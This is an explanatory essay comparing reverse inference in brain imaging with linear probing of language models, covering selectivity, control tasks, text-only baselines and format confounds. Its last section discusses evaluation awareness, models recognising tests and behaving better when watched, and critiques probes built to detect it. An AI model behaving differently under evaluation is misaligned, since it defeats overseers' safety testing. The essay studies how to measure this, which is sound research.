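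For reverse inference, how reliably a region responds to a process matters less than how rarely it responds to anything else (its selectivity). Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, quote an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni. If difficult memory tasks activate a region 80% of the time, and tasks involving pain, emotion and recognition also activate it about 80% of the time, the Bayes factor is 1 and activation provides no evidence of memory. A region that responded to only 19% of language tasks, and to 1% of other tasks, would have a Bayes factor of 19 for language.

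Inactivity was even less informative in Poldrack's data. Broca's area was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of other comparisons, so its inactivity lowers the probability that a comparison involved language only from a prior of 50% to 47%.

Selectivity also depends on the size of the region chosen. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and fell to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Broca's area, as anatomists often define it, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so typical claims about "activity in Broca's area" probably rested on evidence near the weak end of this range.

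These numbers depend on what the database contains. If neuroscientists had run more experiments on other processes that activate the region, the 8.5% would have been higher and the Bayes factor lower. BrainMap's categories were also broad ("language", "attention", "memory"), whereas researchers usually want to infer something more specific. A probe's false-positive rate also depends on the sample, so a rate measured on one set of neutral texts may not hold for another.

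### Defences of reverse inference

In *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, Hutzler (2014) argued that cognitive processes can be inferred from imaging data, and proposed calculating the probabilities conditional on the task. A region with many functions across all tasks may have only one plausible function during a reading task. Every probability in Bayes' theorem is then conditional on people reading, which can raise both the prior and the selectivity.

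Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis but thought few real cases met the favourable conditions it described. Researchers rarely have earlier data from very similar tasks, and they use reverse inference mostly when they don't know what to expect. He also objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which peer reviewers had begun to use, because he had never held that such inferences were worthless.

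Edouard Machery (2014) proposed dropping the prior. As Calzavarini and Cevolani describe his approach, researchers compare how probable the activation is under competing hypotheses. If fear activates a region in 60% of experiments and anger in 10%, activation favours fear over anger by a factor of 6, and researchers don't have to estimate how common fear is. But if surprise also activates the region in 60% of experiments, activation doesn't favour fear over surprise, and it doesn't show that any of the three is probably present.

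Calzavarini and Cevolani defend a weaker form of reverse inference, in which researchers use activation to form a hypothesis, then test it in later experiments. They contrast this with strong reverse inference, in which researchers accept the best available explanation as true. That explanation may still be wrong if they have not thought of the right one. The weak form needs little selectivity, since a poor hypothesis wastes only the time spent testing it.

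Another response was to compare theories instead of labelling regions. Henson (2006) proposed using qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between theories, which he called forward inference. Suppose one theory predicts that two tasks use the same processes, and another predicts that they differ in at least one. If the tasks produce different patterns, the second theory gains support. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* states that this assumes different brain regions do not support the same process within the experiment. The theory of identical processes can only be supported by a failure to find differences, an asymmetry that discrimination tests share.

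### Why pattern classifiers did not remove the problem

From 2001, instead of averaging activity across a region, neuroscientists increasingly used multivariate pattern analysis, which trains a classifier on the activity of many voxels at once. The method is essentially probing, with voxels in place of the numbers in an activation vector. Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argued that it improves reverse inference. The classifier learns each task's activity pattern within one experiment, so researchers don't have to rely on what other experiments found in the same region.

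In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf replies that a classifier can separate two tasks without revealing a difference in the cognitive process of interest. If the tasks require different button presses, activity in the motor cortex will distinguish them. Researchers can exclude the motor cortex, but the regions they care about may also contain irrelevant information.

The classifier's weights aren't a reliable guide to where the information is, either. Weiskopf cites work by Haufe and colleagues (2014) in which a region with no information about the task can receive twice the weight of a region that has some. A small example shows how. Let $s$ be the signal and $n$ be noise that affects two voxels:

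$$x_1=s+2n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The second voxel contains no signal, but the best classifier computes $x_1-2x_2=s$ because subtracting twice the second voxel cancels the noise in the first. The second voxel's weight is larger in magnitude, so a map of the weights would wrongly highlight it.

A more accurate classifier can also have less stable weights. In a study by Rasmussen and colleagues (2012), changing one setting of a classifier reduced its accuracy from about 72% to 50%, while the correlation between weight maps from repeated training rose from 0 to 0.5. The most accurate version gave essentially unrelated maps each time, so anyone who used it to identify which regions mattered would have reached a different conclusion after retraining.

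Weiskopf distinguishes predictive from functional reverse inference. Predictive reverse inference requires only that activity be a reliable sign of a process, just as a blood test can reliably indicate a disease without measuring its cause. Functional reverse inference also requires that the activity carry out the process. Classifiers can therefore predict very well without supporting functional claims. For instance, a brain signature of deception might be accurate enough to use in court without having anything to do with how the brain forms an intention to deceive.

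This is a fair division, but Poldrack's calculation still applies to predictive inference, because a classifier also has a false-positive rate. That rate can change when people do something that wasn't in the training experiment.

### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists went further and treated successful decoding as evidence about what the brain represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named this the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows.

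- If a classifier can distinguish two conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
- If the brain represents something in patterns of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
- To represent something is to carry information about it in a form that the brain can use.
- A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, much as a neuron does, so the brain could use whatever a linear classifier can read.

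Ritchie and colleagues think the argument fails at the last step. Linear classifiers, which they call "informationally greedy", are simple but will use any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain never uses.

Their main evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), one of the best-understood parts of the brain. V1 neurons represent the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI of the region. However, neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns about 2 mm across in humans, and a typical voxel is more than 2 mm wide, so the scan shouldn't resolve the columns. Researchers have proposed that classifiers use slight imbalances in which columns each voxel covers, large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. So even where a region represents the decoded property,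 as the dictum says it should, the classifier may be getting that property from something else.

Motion is a clearer counterexample, because decoding accuracy was lower in the more specialised region. Most neurons in a region called V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+.

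Linking decoding to behaviour gives some evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. Williams and colleagues (2007) had people distinguish shapes, and could decode the shape category from two visual areas. In one of them, the lateral occipital complex, decoding worked only when people answered correctly. In the other, it worked just as well when they answered wrongly, which suggests that their answers didn't depend on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider a correlation with behaviour sufficient, because the information in a region may only correlate with the information the brain uses.

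They propose to fix this by connecting the geometry of the activity patterns to behaviour through a psychological model. In one model, people categorise an object faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between categories. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each brain pattern lay from a classifier's boundary. As predicted, people responded faster to objects whose patterns were further from the boundary. Other studies test whether objects with similar brain patterns are also the ones people judge to be similar.

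These tests are harder to pass than decoding alone, but Ritchie and colleagues say that the existing results don't yet establish what the brain represents. A confound could explain them. For example, a clear photograph might produce both a more distinct pattern throughout the visual system and a faster response, even if the brain didn't use the pattern the researchers measured.

### Decoding the wrong description

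A simulation shows how decoding can succeed even when researchers are wrong about the code. It used the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, each written as five decimal digits and as 17 binary digits. The binary digits represented voxels, and the decimal digits represented the features that a researcher believes the brain encodes. Linear regression learned from 90% of the numbers to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones.

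For each remaining number, the simulation compared the predicted binary pattern with the true patterns of all 10,000 test numbers. On average, the correct pattern ranked above 70% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. The method works even though the simulated "brain" contains no decimal digits, because the two codes are systematically related. For example, the leftmost binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit nearly determines it.

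The result does rule out an arbitrary relation between the two codes, which would have made it impossible to decode unseen numbers. Because there was no noise, the right description could have reached 100%, so the decimal description's 70% suggests that it is wrong. Real brain data is noisy, so researchers have to estimate how well a perfect model could do, and they should compare several plausible descriptions instead of testing one against chance.

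Two labels can also apply to the same stimuli. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine an experiment in which every living thing is small and every non-living thing is large. A classifier for "living" would then be the same as a classifier for "small". Adding stimuli such as cows and teaspoons would separate the two labels, but another property might still vary with whichever label could still be decoded.

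They discuss a related problem with two-class classifiers. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs by how friendly they look. It will confidently label a friendly teddy bear a dog, although a teddy bear is neither. A rabbit that looks equally friendly and aloof gets a score near the boundary, even though it resembles both cats and dogs in many ways. A score near the boundary can therefore mean that an input resembles both classes or neither. Adding a neutral class helps distinguish these cases. For the same reason, a probe trained only to tell fear from anger could label a recipe "fear".

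### Training in one setting and testing in another

Neuroscientists use classifiers to look for similarities as well as differences, through transfer tests. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) calls this method cross-classification. For example, researchers might train a classifier on scans of people seeing objects and test it on scans of people touching the same objects.

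In an early example, Kamitani and Tong (2005) trained a classifier on brain scans of people looking at lines tilted at either 45 or 135 degrees. Then they showed people both sets of lines at once and asked them to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended set nearly 80% of the time, so attending to one set produced activity similar to seeing that set alone.

Cross-classification can distinguish cases that ordinary decoding cannot. Dinstein and colleagues (2008) scanned people while they performed or watched the hand gestures from rock, paper, scissors. In the anterior intraparietal sulcus, classifiers could identify which gesture a person was performing or watching. But classifiers trained on one condition failed on the other. The region might contain two intermingled groups of neurons, one involved in performing gestures and the other in observing them.

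Two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues challenged that conclusion. They selected voxels along the folded surface of the cortex instead of in spheres, and found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the better voxel selection may explain the difference. In a later study, transfer worked for actions seen from a first-person viewpoint but failed for those seen from a third-person viewpoint, so a successful transfer may hold for only some of the cases its label covers.

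Transfer may also work in only one direction. Oosterhof and colleagues (2012) found that a classifier trained on imagined actions could identify performed ones, but not the reverse. This could happen if some voxels respond in both settings and others respond strongly only when people move. A classifier trained on movement would rely mostly on the movement-only voxels, which don't help identify imagined actions. One trained on imagination would have to use the shared voxels, which are also informative during movement. Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions, since otherwise researchers can report only the better result.

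A transfer score should be compared with the classifier's accuracy on new scans from its own setting. If a classifier scores 60% in the other setting, which is above chance, nearly all of what it learned transfers if it scores 62% in its own setting, but most of it doesn't if it scores 95% there.

A confound can also produce above-chance transfer. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of two objects, one of which attracts more attention whether people see it or hear it. Using more objects that differ in several ways makes such an explanation less plausible.

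Knops and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier that told leftward from rightward eye movements with about 70% accuracy, then applied it unchanged to people doing arithmetic. With "right" counted as addition and "left" as subtraction, it was correct about 55% of the time. Weiskopf gives the breakdown as 61% for addition and 49% for subtraction, which means the classifier also answered "right" for 51% of subtractions, only 10 percentage points less often than for additions. The researchers concluded that the region contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf objects that this brings back the original problem, since activity in the region might indicate an eye movement, addition or some more abstract operation common to both.

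### Physical pain and social rejection

The best-known dispute about shared representation in brain imaging is over whether social rejection hurts the way an injury does. Eisenberger and colleagues (2003) and Kross and colleagues (2011) reported overlapping brain activation for physical pain and social rejection, and interpreted the overlap as evidence of a shared system.

In probing terms, overlapping activation means that two detection tests succeed in the same place, but the patterns there can still differ. Suppose that pain raises activity by 3 units in one voxel and 1 unit in its neighbour, while rejection raises it by 1 and 3. Both raise the average by 2 units, so a map of average activity shows perfect overlap, but a classifier that compares the two voxels can separate pain from rejection every time.

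Woo and colleagues (2014) used classifiers to look for such differences, found patterns that distinguished pain from rejection, and concluded that the two have separate neural representations. Kaplan and colleagues cite this study as an example of how finer patterns can differ even when overall activation is similar.

The classifier results refute the argument from overlap, because they show that the same regions can be active in different ways. They don't exclude a shared component, such as a common signal of distress. To look for one, researchers would have to test a pain classifier on scans of people experiencing rejection.

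A pain classifier's accuracy also depends on the control condition. Wager and colleagues (2013) trained one on people who felt heat ranging from warm to painful. Weiskopf reports that it separated painful from non-painful heat with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The Bayes factor is 0.93/0.07, or about 13, far higher than for Broca's area and language. But this figure is for pain versus harmless warmth. Comparing pain with rejection, or with any other state, requires a separate Bayes factor.

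The dispute returned to reverse inference in 2015, when Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger argued that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain, is selective for pain. If they were right, activity there during rejection would be evidence that rejection involves pain. They used NeuroSynth, a website that automatically extracts terms and brain coordinates from thousands of papers, to compare pain with executive processing, conflict and salience at eight points in the region. Pain had the strongest association at all eight points.

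Calzavarini and Cevolani recount two objections from Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth. He complained that the argument rested largely on comparing pain with three alternatives, though Lieberman and Eisenberger had also compared it with more than 3,000 other terms in the database. He also objected to their ranking the terms by Z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence that an association exists. A weak association can have a high Z-score if enough studies show it, so a high Z-score doesn't mean that a process is the most probable one when the region is active.

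The priors were also a problem. Pain appears in 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%, but NeuroSynth gives every term a prior of 50%. Suppose that with those equal priors, activation gave pain a probability of 80% and memory 60%, which correspond to Bayes factors of 4 and 1.5. With priors of 3.5% and 16%, the same activation would give pain a probability of 13% and memory 22%, which reverses the order. Yarkoni added that how often a topic appears in the literature needn't match how often the process occurs in life, so nobody knows the right priors.

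In this invented case, Machery's approach would still favour pain, because 4 is larger than 1.5. Whether the region "indicates pain" therefore depends on whether that means the activation supports the pain hypothesis more or that the pain hypothesis is more likely to be true. A group of neuroscientists published a critical commentary in 2016, and Lieberman and colleagues replied. Even if Lieberman's group was right about the region's selectivity, the finer patterns for pain and rejection might still differ.

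### Face identity in the macaque brain

Dubois and colleagues (2015) checked fMRI classifiers against recordings from individual neurons in the face patches of macaque monkeys, regions with many neurons that respond to faces. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the classifiers could easily decode which way a face was pointing, in agreement with the recordings. But in the patches towards the front of the brain, the classifiers could not decode whose face it was, although the recordings showed that neurons there strongly represent identity.

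Weiskopf says the likely reason is that neurons that respond to the same identity aren't close together. If a voxel contains an even mixture of neurons, half preferring one face and half preferring another, its total activity is the same for both faces, and no classifier can recover the difference, however much data it has. According to Gessell and colleagues, a typical voxel 3 mm wide in a human scan contains about 630,000 neurons, so it could easily contain such a mixture.

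The study shows that a positive control can mislead. Decoding viewpoint showed that the method worked for information arranged on a scale that the scanner could resolve, but not that it would work for identity. A control has to match the target in how the brain arranges the information, and researchers usually don't know that arrangement.

### What carries over to artificial networks

The voxel problem largely disappears in artificial networks. Researchers can record every number in an activation exactly, without a scanner's noise, and run as many inputs as their computing resources allow. But they can recreate the problem by averaging activations across tokens. If a feature is +1 at half the tokens in a passage and −1 at the rest, its average is zero, and a probe trained on averaged activations will miss it, just as the scanner missed face identity.

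Selectivity and priors matter as much for probing networks as for brain imaging. Poldrack noted that any measurement, including behaviour, has the same limits when used for reverse inference. Selectivity is easier to estimate in networks, because researchers can run a probe on millions of varied texts instead of relying on the experiments in a database. But they still need to know which texts involve the state in question. Pain researchers could compare their classifiers with people's ratings of their own pain, but it is unclear what the equivalent comparison would be for a claim that a model is afraid.

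The argument for the decoder's dictum is somewhat stronger for neural networks than for brains. A unit in a transformer's next MLP computes a weighted sum of a rescaled activation, so the network could in principle extract the same information as a linear probe. But the network's actual weights may not use the probe's direction. As with brain data, a probe can also give large weights to irrelevant coordinates because they help cancel noise.

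The largest difference between brains and neural networks here is how easily researchers can intervene on them. Gessell and colleagues think that robust evidence for representation in brains will probably require interventions, such as stimulating neurons with light or electrodes, which are difficult and often invasive. In a network, changing an activation takes a few lines of code. Gessell and colleagues add that better tools won't be enough without better theory. Neuroscientists have long interpreted certain neurons in the visual cortex as representing the orientation of a line, but under a rival theory, the same responses signal the mismatch between the brain's prediction and the input from the eye.

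## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the text, the labels or the probe itself

Chance accuracy, which neuroscientists usually use as the baseline for a classifier, is too low a standard for a probe on a language model. Simple features of the input text may already predict the label, and a probe with many weights can memorise which label goes with which word. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement with something removed or replaced, and see how much accuracy remains. Only the drop in accuracy is evidence about what they removed or replaced.

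| Baseline | What researchers change | What a gap above it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Each word gets a fixed random label | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Untrained network | The network's weights are random | Training made the concept easier to decode |
| Text-only classifier | Simple features of the text replace the activations | The network computes something beyond those features |
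| Input-layer probe | The probe reads the token vectors before the first layer | Later layers add something |
| The model's own answer | Output scores replace the probe | The activations reveal more than the output does |

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers, for part of speech. For their control task, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew "verb", every "dog" counted as a verb. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it has to guess for words that weren't in its training data.

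Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it could memorise far more of the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Grammar may still account for more of the MLP's accuracy than the 4.5-point gap between real and random tags, because the MLP may not have memorised the real tags even though it could have.

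The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses this information as a shortcut.

Critics objected to the control task itself. Pimentel and colleagues point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in a control task, so the task doesn't resemble language and the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. This seems right to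 me, because an activation that identifies a word also determines any label assigned to it, so the accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe.

### Untrained networks and small training sets

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks with one left at its random starting weights. When probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on part of speech, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags.

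The untrained network had learned no grammar, but its activations mixed each word with its neighbours, so a large probe could memorise combinations of words and their tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by probing for the identity of neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. When they also cut the probe's training data to 1%, the best trained network lost 2 points of accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 9 on the harder task, while the untrained one did worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag.

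Hewitt and Liang's results show why the two baselines work best together. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. The similar accuracies therefore probably had different sources, although comparing accuracy alone would suggest that training made almost no difference.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

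Earlier researchers found clear differences only by shrinking the probe or its training set. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced these adjustments with a single score that includes the effort of learning the task.

Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit and one predicted with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With blocks ending at examples $t_1,\dots,t_S$,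 the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr),$$

where $x$ stands for activations, $y$ for labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a few examples reveal the pattern, later labels are cheap. Random tags stay expensive because the probe must memorise them word by word.

On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. At layer 0, which contains the word vectors before any context is added, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

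### Properties that the task did not need

A probe can also decode a real property that is of no use to the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy. A probe on a network of the same design, trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, reached 82.9%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

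Much of the information the probes detected came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, the accuracy of probing for tense in one network trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In synthetic tests, networks retained even properties that were random noise with respect to their task.

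### What current practice keeps

These older studies used recurrent networks that were tiny by current standards, and most of their probes predicted grammar. The baselines are still in use, though, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check in their 2026 survey. In the better recent studies, researchers design the control around the shortcut they are worried about.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer in another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the real labels can beat the control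 only by separating successes from failures within a position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

Retraining a probe on random labels doesn't show whether the original probe relied on a confound, although some papers use it for that purpose. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a piece of reasoning was valid. Retraining on random labels reduced accuracy to chance, and the paper presented this as validation that the probes weren't learning spurious correlations. But the original probes fell to chance or below on a held-out group of cases that had fooled the model. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to any confound as well as to the concept, so a probe that relies entirely on a confound will pass this check.

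### Classifiers that see only the text

A perfect reader of the text could match any probe's accuracy, so a text-only baseline is useful only if it is deliberately limited, for example to counts of words or short sequences of letters. If a probe beats that baseline, the network has made the concept easier to read from its activations than it is from those counts.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses such baselines to put probe scores on a common scale. The floor is the score that a stated set of simple inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

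$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Probes on a model of gene activity in single cells scored 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. They achieved similar shares of the possible improvement over the floor, 57% on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

Garg then computed floors for four well-known studies of language models. Below, the scores for locations are $R^2$, the share of variance explained, and the other scores are accuracies.

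| What the probe predicts | Simple features | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations within New York City | letter sequences in the place name | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | which player placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | the same | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | letter and word sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
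| A user's age, gender, education or status | word sequences in the conversation | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The Othello floor leaves out the rule that captured discs change colour. A linear probe for black and white did worse than this floor, so disc placement alone could explain its accuracy. The probe did far better than the floor when squares were labelled relative to the player to move, which is strong evidence that the network tracks captures. Letter sequences reached 0.61 for places worldwide, but the published probes for world and US places still recovered 63 to 77% of the headroom, so the New York result doesn't extend to the whole world.

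The role-played conversations were written to reveal the user attributes, so a word counter could find them. The model may also represent these attributes, but the probe's scores on this dataset provide almost no evidence that it does.

A probe can also score low because the ceiling on its score is low. When Garg changed the data given to a small transformer that combined the results of several simulated studies, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the target, while the share of headroom recovered rose only slightly, from 78% to 82%.

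The main weakness of this approach is that the floor depends on the choice of text classifier. A richer classifier would raise it, and researchers who dislike a result can keep adding features until the probe's advantage disappears. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at any probe scores, or reporting several baselines of increasing strength.

### The model's own answer

Researchers often report that a model's activations reveal the correct answer when its output is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how much of this knowledge was really hidden. They asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and repeated this for 1,200 questions. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every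 time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a linear probe tested on unfamiliar logical structures had an AUROC of 0.964.

Before it answers, the model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no". The margin, which is the "yes" score minus the "no" score, distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. It was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes", but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Replacing zero with a threshold fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the margin's AUROC was 0.980 and the probe's was 0.989. Most of the "hidden" knowledge was therefore available in the output scores, and the probe added less as the models grew.

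Villuri and colleagues also tested how well a probe could do from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the equivalent probe with the premises present. The probe without premises may have scored this high because negated conclusions sound implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusions instead used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. This larger gap is much better evidence that the model computes whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

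Their input-layer baseline is less useful. A probe on layer 0 at the last token of the prompt scored exactly 0.500, which they took as confirmation that nothing leaked. But a fixed prompt template always ends with the same token, so the vector there is the same for every prompt and no probe could do better. Averaging the input vectors over the whole prompt would have given the probe the words without their order, so it could have scored above 0.500 if the words alone revealed the label.

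The labels were a problem when the models had to write their own conclusions. Keyword matching first decided which answers were correct, and ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted those labels with an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.856 for the probes. Keyword matching depends partly on an answer's visible features, so anything that tracks those features will predict the labels. Two language-model judges then relabelled the answers, and the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the visible features scored 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model and the probe scored 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

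### When the format is the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning separately. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, using LogiQA as an example of deduction, ARC-Challenge of induction and αNLI of abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

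Each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, with all the deductive questions taken from LogiQA, so a probe for the kind of reasoning was also a probe for the dataset. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, and αNLI offers two possible answers while the others offer four. The probe's perfect score is therefore not evidence that the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning.

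Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each activation from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted this prediction from the activation and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained all of the separation between the classes.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset. Subtracting whatever the dataset predicts therefore makes the average activations of all three groups nearly equal, and logistic regression fails as it did on the four points that no straight line can separate. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model represented deduction, induction and abduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal and suggest leaving the dataset out of the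 regression in future work.

A smaller result also looks wrong. The paper reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of answer options, but labelling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive would be right two-thirds of the time.

No statistical adjustment can separate two variables that never vary independently. Separating the kind of reasoning from the format requires collecting data that includes each kind of reasoning in each format.

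### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use. Several teams trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests and took the probes' success as evidence of evaluation awareness. But the probes may have been detecting format, because benchmark questions tend to have numbered options and standard phrasing, unlike users' requests.

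Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately on Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova took benchmark questions from three standard tests and chat requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and matched the two sets for length. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite suitable chat requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as test material in a conversational format.

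A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. A paired probe was trained on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
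| Dialogue lines from a benchmark | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions tracked format almost perfectly. Rewriting the requests in formal academic language without changing their layout made little difference, and the probe still classified nearly all of them as deployment. High accuracy on the usual comparison is therefore very weak evidence that a model detects that it is being tested.

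Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. I don't think the data support this, because all the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did. The paired probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT requests, even after they were rewritten. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as evaluation, although these lines contain little to suggest a test. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests designed to test models, but the probe classified all 920 prompts from them as deployment. The model might have represented these prompts as genuine requests, but a probe that recognises sources would give the same result.

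In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) avoided the format problem during training. They used 16 pairs of matched prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as the probe's direction. Both prompts in a pair have the same format, so format can't determine the direction. On new prompts, the direction separated real conversations from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models.

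The problem here is the test set, because conversations and MASK questions differ in format and subject, so a direction that responds to, say, formal instructions could also separate them. The control with random directions rules out only the possibility that any direction would separate them. It doesn't establish Heidari and colleagues' conclusion that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. The choice of layer also matters, since the AUROC was below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. Heidari and colleagues control for format only in training, whereas Devbunova's test set controls for format but not for source.

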